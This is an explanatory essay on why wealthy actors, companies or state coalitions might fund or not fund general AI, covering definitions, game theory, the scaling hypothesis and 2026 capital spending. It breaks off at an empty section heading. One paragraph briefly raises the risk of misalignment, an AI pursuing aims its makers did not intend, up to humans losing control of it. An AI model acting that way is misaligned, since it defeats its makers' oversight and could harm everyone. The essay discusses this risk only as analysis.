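# Why a wealthy actor or a large cooperative project might, or might not, build a general artificial intelligence

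## What does building a general AI require, and who could do it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that does essentially all intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Potential funders are the rich people, companies, governments and groups of governments that could pay for an attempt to build it. Few of them tried before 2020, but private companies have since taken up the work on a scale that only states could once manage.

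General AI could bring its owner great wealth or power. But an attempt to build it could cost a fortune and produce nothing, or it could succeed and create an AI that does harm its owner cannot undo. A funder's decision also depends on what it expects other funders to do, so the subject involves both economics and the theory of cooperation.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a machine must be. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how to tell when a huge state project could achieve AGI, defines it as broad and flexible systems that are at least at human level in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, defining AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects that this makes what counts as intelligence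 depend on wages, regulation and labour markets (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. The note acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. The cost requirement matters to a funder because a machine that matched a good lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would be a poor investment, even though it would be a major scientific achievement.

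*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, offers a more measurable standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. Both models are now old, but the unevenness the tests revealed is still why the choice of definition matters. AI's abilities are jagged, far ahead of people in some tasks and behind them in others, so it could meet one definition years before it meets another. If AI improved at the same pace in everything, as the policy researcher Helen Toner points out, a system might meet all the definitions at about the same time.

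In December 2026 the best AI systems meet several looser definitions of AGI, but not the one that opened this section, which requires them to do essentially all intellectual work at the level of capable humans. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. There is still strong evidence behind their enthusiasm. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the model that Anthropic released in November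 to be "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked it to launch a business, and it produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from his MBA students at the end of a semester. When he asked it to recreate a famous literature course, it first built a website that was accurate but joyless, and did not notice the problem. The research group Epoch AI then tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of employees.

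The choice of definition has also had financial stakes. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, made AGI a contractual trigger. That trigger is gone, and Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

### Four requirements

An attempt to build AGI needs money, a workable method, a funder who believes the method will succeed, and a reason to want the result. Any of these can be missing even when the others are present.

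Atomic physics shows most clearly that money is not enough without a known method. Levin and Maas suggest that if the United States had devoted 40% of its national income to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on at the same time, such as isotope separation and the design of explosive lenses, so nobody could have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 they had done so. Even then, a university department that understood every part could not have built a bomb by itself, because the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, took about 0.4% of American national income at its peak. The same share of the economy in 2020 was about $80 billion a year.

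Wealthy actors won't fund even a sound method for building general AI unless they believe it will work. In 2020, by Levin and Maas's count, five technology companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple) each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development, yet no AI laboratory had secured funding of even a few billion a year. Levin and Maas inferred that no wealthy funder had seen a convincing case that AGI was close. They also allowed that the companies might be wrong, and that a workable method might already exist, which was to build much larger versions of the language models of the day.

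Motive affects how much a funder will spend, as well as whether it spends at all. The governments behind the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had the money, a design and good reason to be confident in it. They shared a cost that averaged about $475 million a year for ten years. That is far less than was spent on the Manhattan Project, and Levin and Maas attribute the difference to strategic urgency, because no country feared what would happen if a rival found a new particle first.

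### Three kinds of builder

A rich person or a company can move fastest, since one owner or one board decides. A company has to offer its investors a return, whereas a rich individual may pay for AGI out of curiosity, idealism or vanity and answer to nobody. Both are limited by how much money they have and how much of the value they can keep. Forethought thinks regulated private development would bring more innovation than a centralised project, and less risk that one body gathers too much power. But it also warns of a race, in which each builder speeds up or takes less care because a rival might finish first.

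A single government wants security and influence more than profit. It can do things that no company can, such as levy taxes, commission power stations, waive planning and environmental rules, or promise to buy chips years ahead. But it needs political will that lasts through changes of leadership. If it succeeds, the rest of the world has reason for alarm. Forethought's main worry about a project run by the United States alone is that no outside power would constrain it, which raises the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI.

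Several companies or governments could instead fund and control one project together. Pooling money and talent might give them a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project run by a coalition of democracies. The drawbacks are slower decisions, more people a spy could steal secrets from, and a long negotiation over who is in charge. In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, but every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case the Americans tried to seize them once the AGI was running.

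A project can mix these forms. Forethought would have its coalition hire existing companies to do the work, and Levin and Maas imagine a government secretly backing private firms. In such cases the funder and the builder have different aims.

### Why rivals find it hard to share the work

Some of what an AGI project produces would benefit people who never paid for it. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and the provider cannot exclude anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays to install one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. Scientific ideas are also public goods unless a patent protects them. If a funder discovers how to build AGI, or how to make it safe, and publishes the answer, its competitors benefit too.

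Free-riding is enjoying the benefit of a shared effort without contributing to it. In an eighteenth-century passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *The Free Rider Problem*, David Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. On Hume's reasoning, three or four governments are more likely to share the cost of AGI than all the members of the United Nations are.

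The prisoner's dilemma is the purest form of the same temptation. The encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Bob and Sally can face the same dilemma over a local radio station that would be worth 100 to each of them and costs 150 to set up. If they share the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. In each cell of the table, Bob's result comes before Sally's.

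| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If Sally pays, Bob gets 100 by keeping his money and only 25 by sharing the cost. If Sally does not pay, he gets nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by paying. Bob does better by cheating whatever Sally does, and she reasons the same way, so neither pays and the radio station isn't built. Game theorists write this ordering of payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to cheat a partner who cooperates, R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the punishment when both cheat, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Levin and Maas expect states to face this game once it looks as if a large enough budget could produce AGI quickly.

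The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but more certain meal.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, since 4 is more than 3. In symbols, R is now greater than T, so nobody gains by deserting a reliable partner. But a hare is worth 3 for certain, while the stag is worth 4 multiplied by the probability that the partner stays, so a sensible hunter waits for the stag only if that probability is above three in four. Two people who both want the stag, and would both keep a promise to wait for it, can still go home with hares because neither was sure of the other. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt,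 but it doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has the most to gain by cheating.

Which of these games rival AI builders are playing depends on how they rank the outcomes. One idea that favors racing is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Late in a game of Monopoly, for example, one player may own hotels on every side of the board, and nothing the others do will change the result. A builder who thinks AGI would give its owner that kind of lead will be strongly tempted to race and strongly afraid of being the one who held back.

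The risk of misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, weakens the temptation to race. Badly chosen targets misdirect people in the same way. A call centre that pays its staff for every call they finish will get many short calls that leave customers' problems unsolved. The consequences could be far worse with an AI more capable than its makers, and could include humans losing control of it. If haste makes misalignment more likely, the winner of a careless race may get an AI that it cannot use, or one that harms everyone, including the winner. A builder who believes this has less to gain from cheating on an agreement to go slowly, so its situation becomes more like a stag hunt.

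### Two separate questions

Whether someone will build AGI is a separate question from whether it would be good if they did, though people who argue about AGI often confuse the two. In the radio station example, Bob and Sally don't get a station even though they both want one and it is worth more to them than it costs. Conversely, two rivals may race to build AGI even though they agree that the race is dangerous, because each thinks the other might build it. Evidence that AGI would be harmful is therefore weak evidence that nobody will build it, unless the harm would fall on the builder and the builder believes this. A funder's budget, beliefs and fear of rivals are good predictors of whether it will try to build AGI, but they are poor evidence of whether other people should want it to succeed.

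## Why did so few funders try before 2020?

Many rich people, companies and governments could have paid for a serious attempt at general AI in the decades before 2020, but almost none did. One explanation is that money could not yet buy progress, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Another is that a workable method existed, at least by the late 2010s, but people with large budgets did not believe in it. The difference matters if we want to use spending to judge how close AGI is. If money could not have helped, the funders were right to wait, and a sudden rise in their spending would be a sign that something had changed. If they simply lacked belief, an affordable opportunity can go unused for years, so low spending is evidence of their doubt but only weak evidence that AGI is far away.

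### When can money buy progress?

Levin and Maas answer this with the idea of surface area, meaning how far researchers can divide a problem into parts that more people and money can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of ideas that each depend on the one before, so hiring a thousand more researchers does little to speed up progress. Atomic physics had a small surface area in 1932, when even a huge budget would probably not have produced a bomb quickly.

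Surface area grows as theory improves. It may eventually become so large that spending roughly ten to a hundred times as much as existing projects did could finish the job within a few years, when it would otherwise take more than a decade. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway. They take "a few years" to mean about three and a half, the length of the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, the length of the Apollo programme.

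They saw three possibilities in 2020. AI research might still be approaching the runway, with basic discoveries about intelligence yet to come. It might already be there, if much larger versions of the day's language models would be enough. Or there might never be a runway, because the last step would be a single cheap idea that suddenly made existing machines far more capable, and more funding would not produce that idea any sooner. They thought the first most likely. They doubted the third because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Human Genome Project had all needed large-scale engineering.

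Levin and Maas also proposed six signs that the runway is near:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They have a production function, a formula for how much performance improves with more data, training time or computing power.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy in any quantity, than on rare talent.
- There are several ways round each likely obstacle, so one failure does not stop the work.
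- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed actors change their behaviour. A laboratory might suddenly raise far more money, for instance, or a government might start to treat AI research as a national asset.

### What the early attempts bought

Some funders did try early. The largest American attempt was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its total cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA wanted machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. It pictured the research as a pyramid, with chip-making near the bottom, then computer design, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. It planned to develop every layer at the same time and join them together.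 To sell the plan, it also promised the armed services a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and software for managing battles.

All three products depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules that engineers have written. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had 475 rules, which took twenty person-years to produce. By 1983 a good system held about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA planned for systems that would hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second.

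The initiative produced the faster computers but not the general-purpose expert system. The driverless vehicle could find the edge of the road only on some days, because shadows and the low autumn sun interfered with its vision software. When engineers fitted a device that turned the camera to follow bends, the vehicle veered back and forth until it ran off the road. Some of the money was well spent, though. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and computers with thousands of processors working in parallel proved practical. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the initiative's spending on AI.

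Roland and Shiman put much of the blame for the main goal's failure on management. The initiative went through at least eight management schemes as its directors changed, and nobody ever joined the parts together. Gwern, an independent writer on technology, reviewed their book in *ARPA and SCI* (2018) and thought the managers had hardly mattered, because expert systems would have failed however well DARPA had run the programme. Later history supports his view. Computers became about a million times faster than the ones DARPA had hoped for, but nobody could use that speed to build a general expert system. The possible combinations of rules multiplied too quickly, and engineers could not write down everything that a person knows. A lack of computing power cannot explain the failure, since it continued after computing power became cheap, even though the initiative was small beside the Manhattan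 Project. DARPA had a detailed list of sub-problems, which is the first of the six signs, but had chosen the wrong sub-problems.

Fear of Japan had helped DARPA get the money. In 1982 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort with the country's computer companies to create a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that it was to cost billions of dollars and rival the American drive to reach the Moon. The actual investment was ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, and the project employed around 100 young engineers. They based their design on logic, with a computer that would hold facts and rules and use many processors to draw conclusions from them in parallel.

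In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that the country's computer industry wanted. The article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, says the government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, remarked that critics had once called it reckless and now complained that it had not reached such grand goals. Japan was famous for sticking to long-term plans, but here that was a weakness, because the project kept to the path it had chosen in 1982 while the computer industry moved in another direction.

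Two foreign computer scientists who assessed the project that month were kinder. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the approach from the start, judged that the engineers had reached their technical goals and shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success. He argued that Japan had nothing else to choose in 1982, since neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, were "a good seven years away". He meant this as a defence, but it is also good evidence that the money came too early, because the best method available could not do the job.

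In the early 1980s, researchers knew about neural networks but could not run useful ones. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, heard a lecture on them as a student in about 1981 and built one with friends in the laboratory. It solved some small puzzles, but on its first real problem it ran for a night and another day without settling on an answer, so they gave up and returned to writing rules. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) estimates that a 2020 graphics chip could have done the same computing in 0.8 milliseconds.

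Some American companies also responded to the Japanese project by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat thought that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people who have died do not go to work the next day. His team set out to write this knowledge down by hand, one statement at a time. Cyc moved to its own company in the mid-1990s and continued for decades, unusually long for an AI project, but never became a general AI. The work depended on skilled people, not equipment, so doubling the budget could at best double the number of statements, and nobody knew how many would be enough.

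### A method without believers

The shortage of workable methods explains the 1980s well, but it explains 2020 less convincingly. In May of that year OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet, but it could translate, do some arithmetic or unscramble anagrams if a user showed it a few examples. Its design was about two years old, and the main change was its size.

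Gwern took GPT-3 as strong support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from simple learning programs once they have enough data and computing power. Part of the evidence was a curve. OpenAI's researchers had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing power used in training rises, approximately as

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the error and C is the amount of computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of them, which gives an error of 1.73, and a thousand times as much computing would give 1.24. Every tenfold increase cuts the error by about a tenth.

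This formula was close to the production function that Levin and Maas were looking for, but it predicts how well a model will guess the next word, not what the model will be able to do. Gwern asked what abilities the lower error would bring, answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody else who did. An executive who saw the curve in 2020 could accept it and still doubt that lower error would lead to general intelligence.

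Google was in the best position to take the risk. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it had the chips, the money and the staff. Gwern argued that Google's two strong AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had not trained a model like GPT-3 because they did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. In his account, Google Brain was interested in very large models mostly when it could expect to use them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind wanted AGI, but expected to spend another decade or two inventing equivalents of the brain's abilities one by one. It had Google's money and saw no need to take the risk. OpenAI was smaller and poorer and could not have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose by trying a different one.

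This is an outsider's reading of what the laboratories published, and Google may have had reasons it kept to itself. Some other evidence supports this reading. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, the largest comparable model from anyone else was still Microsoft's, which was a tenth of the size. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, gave a similar account of neural networks in general. He said that the ideas were all there, and that once researchers had enough data and computing power, they still needed "conviction". He was hardly neutral, since his own conviction had led to success. By 2022 both of Google's laboratories had turned to scaling, and Gwern thought that the company's difficulty in releasing products had become the larger obstacle.

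He had earlier expressed the general problem as a rough formula, in which resources times fanaticism is less than a small constant. This makes sense as a description of the people available. Those with large budgets are too cautious to risk them on a strange idea, and those who would risk everything on it have small budgets. A reader objected that the sign looked wrong because money and zeal both help, but the formula describes how rarely the two occur together. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks in 2012, ran on two graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each. Many companies could have paid for a similar experiment years earlier, but nobody ran one until a graduate student could afford it.

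Funders' disbelief can explain perhaps the last eight years of inaction before 2020, but in the decades before that the main obstacle was a lack of computing power. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of work. IBM's Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to reach one petaflop/s, would have needed about ten years to do it. By 2012 the fastest machines were more than ten times faster, and a government willing to give one up for a year or so could have supplied enough computing power. In the 1990s even a fully convinced funder could not have done so. Gwern therefore goes too far in suggesting that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computers and scientific budgets.

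Disbelief also gave way slowly after GPT-3, although Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, feared a sudden rush of investment. An overhang, in his sense, is a period when people could build a transformative AI but haven't because nobody realises it's possible. In July 2020 he forecast that GPT-3 would, within months, prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger. His argument was mostly about budgets. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital expenditure, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology further from market. Jones thought executives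 only had to stop seeing language models as blue-sky research and start asking how many quarters it would take to make a profit from them.

Jones looked for obstacles other than money. The known scaling curve might break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Nobody had tried to link half a million chips for a single training run. Chip supply was also a problem, because GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project a hundred times larger would have taken roughly a whole quarter's sales. Rivals might also copy one another's models until nobody made much profit, leaving less reason to pay for the first one. Jones thought some of these constraints might cause delays of more than a few months, but he doubted that a lack of profit would hold companies back while there was so much human work to replace.

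Nine months later nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones called his own post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still believed that companies could run far larger projects, but admitted that persuading the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He said he had mistakenly treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and knew of nobody else who had done the same, even among people already worried about AI. Models on the scale he had forecast took years rather than months to arrive.

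The slow response is good evidence that doubt about the scaling hypothesis was part of the problem, because the money was available throughout. But some of the obstacles on Jones's list were also real. A company that fully accepted the hypothesis in the summer of 2020 would still have had to find the chips and learn how to connect them.

### What can low spending prove?

In 2020 Levin and Maas treated the behaviour of rich actors, including the low spending of the five big technology companies, as "a fairly strong signal" that AI research had not reached the runway. Governments seemed equally unconvinced, since a secret American or Chinese project would probably have started persistent rumours, and Levin and Maas found no credible ones.

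The strength of this argument depends on how likely rich actors are to miss a real opportunity. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that research has or has not reached the runway, and that nobody would spend heavily without one. If there is only a 10% chance that all the rich actors would overlook a real runway, the lack of heavy spending should lower the observer's estimate that one exists from 50% to about 9%. If that chance is 80%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. These percentages are only illustrations. Levin and Maas assumed that well-informed actors with a lot at stake would probably notice a runway. Gwern's account of Google, and Jones's experience after GPT-3, suggest that they might well not, or that they might notice and still hesitate.

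The inaction of five companies is also weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. A Microsoft executive considering spending a billion dollars on language models can see that Google isn't doing so, and may conclude that Google knows something. Google's executives can draw the same conclusion about Microsoft. Gwern complained that AI experts were so concerned to seem respectable that they would have expressed the same doubts in public whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If he is right, those doubts are not evidence against it.

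Laboratories can also work on large models without announcing them. DeepMind began work on Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, soon enough after GPT-3 appeared that Gwern later counted the laboratory as a quick convert, but the public did not learn about Gopher until December 2021. For much of that time, an outsider who counted published models would have thought that DeepMind was still unconvinced. Heavy spending can be just as misleading, because funders can start too early. DARPA and the Japanese government both spent heavily on machine intelligence in the 1980s, when the field was nowhere near the point at which a large project could have built a general intelligence. Levin and Maas accept that funders can make this mistake, but say that the possibility of such a project would deserve attention even if nine out of ten attempts were premature.

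Later events have weakened Levin and Maas's inference that research was probably not on the runway. The leading AI systems of December 2026, which meet several of the looser definitions of AGI, descend from the language models of 2020. Companies built them in about six years, within the eight that Levin and Maas allowed for a sprint down the runway. Research may therefore have been on the runway, or very near it, when they wrote.

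It is hard to be sure, because making models bigger was not enough. Developers also had to add methods that GPT-3 lacked, notably large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason by rewarding it for good answers. Nobody in 2020 could have reliably estimated the cost of doing so. Levin and Maas allow for some theoretical difficulties on the runway, provided a funder could be confident that enough well-paid computer scientists would eventually solve them. It is easier to judge now than in 2020 whether reinforcement learning was that kind of difficulty. No system has yet met the strict definition of AGI, so the length of the runway is still unknown.

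Cost is another reason not to assume that every funder who refused to spend doubted the scaling hypothesis. Gwern extended the scaling curve to the point where a model would predict text as well as a person does, and estimated that this would take about 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3. At 2020 prices, that would have cost around $10 trillion, or about half of a year's American national income. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and expected the price to fall to about $1 billion by 2038. A funder who fully believed the scaling hypothesis in 2020, and trusted this estimate, would still have been right to refuse to pay for all of it at once. But the next step, a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, would have cost Google about $1 billion, a small part of its annual budget. Google's reluctance to try is much better evidence that it did not believe the hypothesis.

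## What does it cost, and who can pay?

In 2020 Google did not risk $1 billion on a larger model. By the autumn of 2026 its parent, Alphabet, was spending that much about every two days on data centres and other equipment, and three other American companies were spending on a similar scale. Many funders now believe in the method, but most of them cannot afford to compete.

### Megaprojects and data centres

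Levin and Maas collected the costs of some large public projects to judge what a government might pay for AGI. GPT-3 cost very little by comparison. They estimated that the computing for its training cost $12 million, less than the combined price of the missiles on one fully loaded F-35 fighter and the helmet its pilot uses to aim them.

Developers have disclosed little about the cost of training. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. A single training run is only part of a laboratory's spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on running models for customers.

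The table compares these figures with the 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) of the four biggest spenders. The company figures are forecasts that Fitzgerald (2026) compiled from the companies' October results in *Follow the CAPEX*. The public project costs come from Levin and Maas (2020).

| Project | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo programme, at peak | $80 billion a year, scaled to the US economy of 2020 | US government |
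| F-35 fighter | $16 billion a year for 60 years | US government |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion a year for 10 years | Several governments |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion a year for 12 years | Several governments |
| Large Hadron Collider | $475 million a year for 10 years | Several governments |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | $12 million | OpenAI |
| Training GPT-4 (released 2023) | More than $100 million | OpenAI |
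| Training a leading model (2024) | About $1 billion | AI laboratories |
| OpenAI's computing (2024) | About $7 billion | OpenAI |
| Meta's capital expenditure (2026) | $135–145 billion | Meta |
| Microsoft's capital expenditure (2026) | $170 billion | Microsoft |
| Alphabet's capital expenditure (2026) | $195–205 billion | Alphabet |
| Amazon's capital expenditure (2026) | $220 billion | Amazon |
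| All four companies (2026) | $720–740 billion | The four companies |

In January the four companies expected to spend a little over $640 billion between them, and by July the forecast had risen to $720–745 billion. The top of the range fell slightly in October because Microsoft could not get all the capacity it had ordered. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

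American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, was $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The four companies' spending is about 2.2% of that, more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. A government that matched the project's 0.4% would spend about $130 billion a year today, and even Meta, the smallest spender of the four, plans to spend more than that. GDP has since grown at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but this barely changes the result.

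The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean that 2.2% of the American economy is working on AGI. The companies build data centres all over the world, and much of the equipment they install in the United States is imported, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the boom's net contribution to GDP as more modest than the spending. Some of the money also goes to things other than AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes, and its cloud division accounted for only about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent between July and September.

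Most importantly, a data centre full of AI chips may be used to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. No public figure separates the two uses across all four companies. But they would need to devote only about 18% of their combined capital expenditure to developing AGI to match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy, and they may well do so. That money would still be less concentrated than the Manhattan Project's, because it is split among rivals who often duplicate each other's work.

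### How companies came to afford it

Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". They thought only a few of the richest states could pay for one. This was a reasonable view at the time. The largest outside investment in an AI laboratory that they mentioned was the $1 billion Microsoft had promised OpenAI over several years.

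Spending on AI rose in steps, and each step brought in some of the money for the next. AI companies could sell each generation of models while they developed the following one, and could rent their computers to other businesses in the meantime. Some people had instead expected one very large increase in spending before there was anything to show for it. The Manhattan Project had to work that way because an unfinished atomic bomb could not be sold.

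Amazon's sales from cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet, grew 39.3% in a year, to an annual rate of $184 billion, Amazon (2026) reported in October. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Not all of these sales come from AI, but the companies say AI is driving much of the growth.

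Even so, revenue no longer covers the cost. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion but had negative free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure, of $9.1 billion. Both are possible because a company pays for a server at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the server's useful life. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure came to 121% of the cash from its operations. The company more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, whereas a year earlier it had been buying back its own shares.

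Meta is also using outsiders' money. It will own only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald says should cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion and start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Meta also plans to sell non-voting shares, which would raise cash but leave its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

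The companies can spend like this for only so long. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors, "We can fund this plan." But a public company needs its investors to agree. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, which Chittum reports was the worst trading day in its history. AI spending was not the only cause, since growth in its search business had also slowed, but the fall shows that lenders and shareholders could halt an attempt that the company's managers still believed in. Whether the spending will earn a profit depends on how much of AGI's value a funder can keep.

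Levin and Maas were therefore wrong about what private actors could afford. Companies can raise $130 billion a year, though it isn't certain that any one of them yet spends that much on developing AGI itself. They raised the money by selling services along the way, which the comparison with the atomic bomb made easy to overlook.

### Who else could pay alone?

Meta's budget of about $140 billion, the lowest of the four, is a useful estimate of what a funder that wants to own its computers would spend in a year to work at the frontier (among the makers of the most capable models). Almost no private person could pay that. Elon Musk became the first person with a fortune of $500 billion in October 2025, according to Forbes, and that sum would last less than four years at Meta's rate of spending. He would also have to sell shares to raise the cash, and a sale that large would push down their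 price.

Sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, look more able to pay. Norway's, the world's largest, held about $2 trillion in late 2025, enough to match Meta's rate of spending for fourteen years. But the Norwegian government aims to withdraw only about 3% a year, or $60 billion, and already spends that on public services. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had a little over $900 billion at the end of 2024, much of it in domestic projects that it could not quickly turn into cash.

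To match Meta, a medium-sized state would have to spend a large share of a year's GDP, about 12% in the Netherlands and nearly 4% in Britain, which is well above what Britain spends on defence. China could do it for about 0.75% of its GDP and the United States for 0.43%. Only these two countries could pay without an effort much larger, relative to their economies, than the Manhattan Project was.

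A funder can join more cheaply by owning a laboratory and renting the computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done. OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024, and the four companies' capital expenditure has nearly tripled since then. If a leading laboratory's computing bill had grown at the same rate, it would now be about $20 billion a year, though this estimate is crude and probably low. The very richest people could afford that for several years, and it would cost Britain about 0.6% of its GDP. But the laboratory would depend on its suppliers, most of which are building their own AI and may prefer to keep the best chips for themselves when supplies are short.

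### The cost of following

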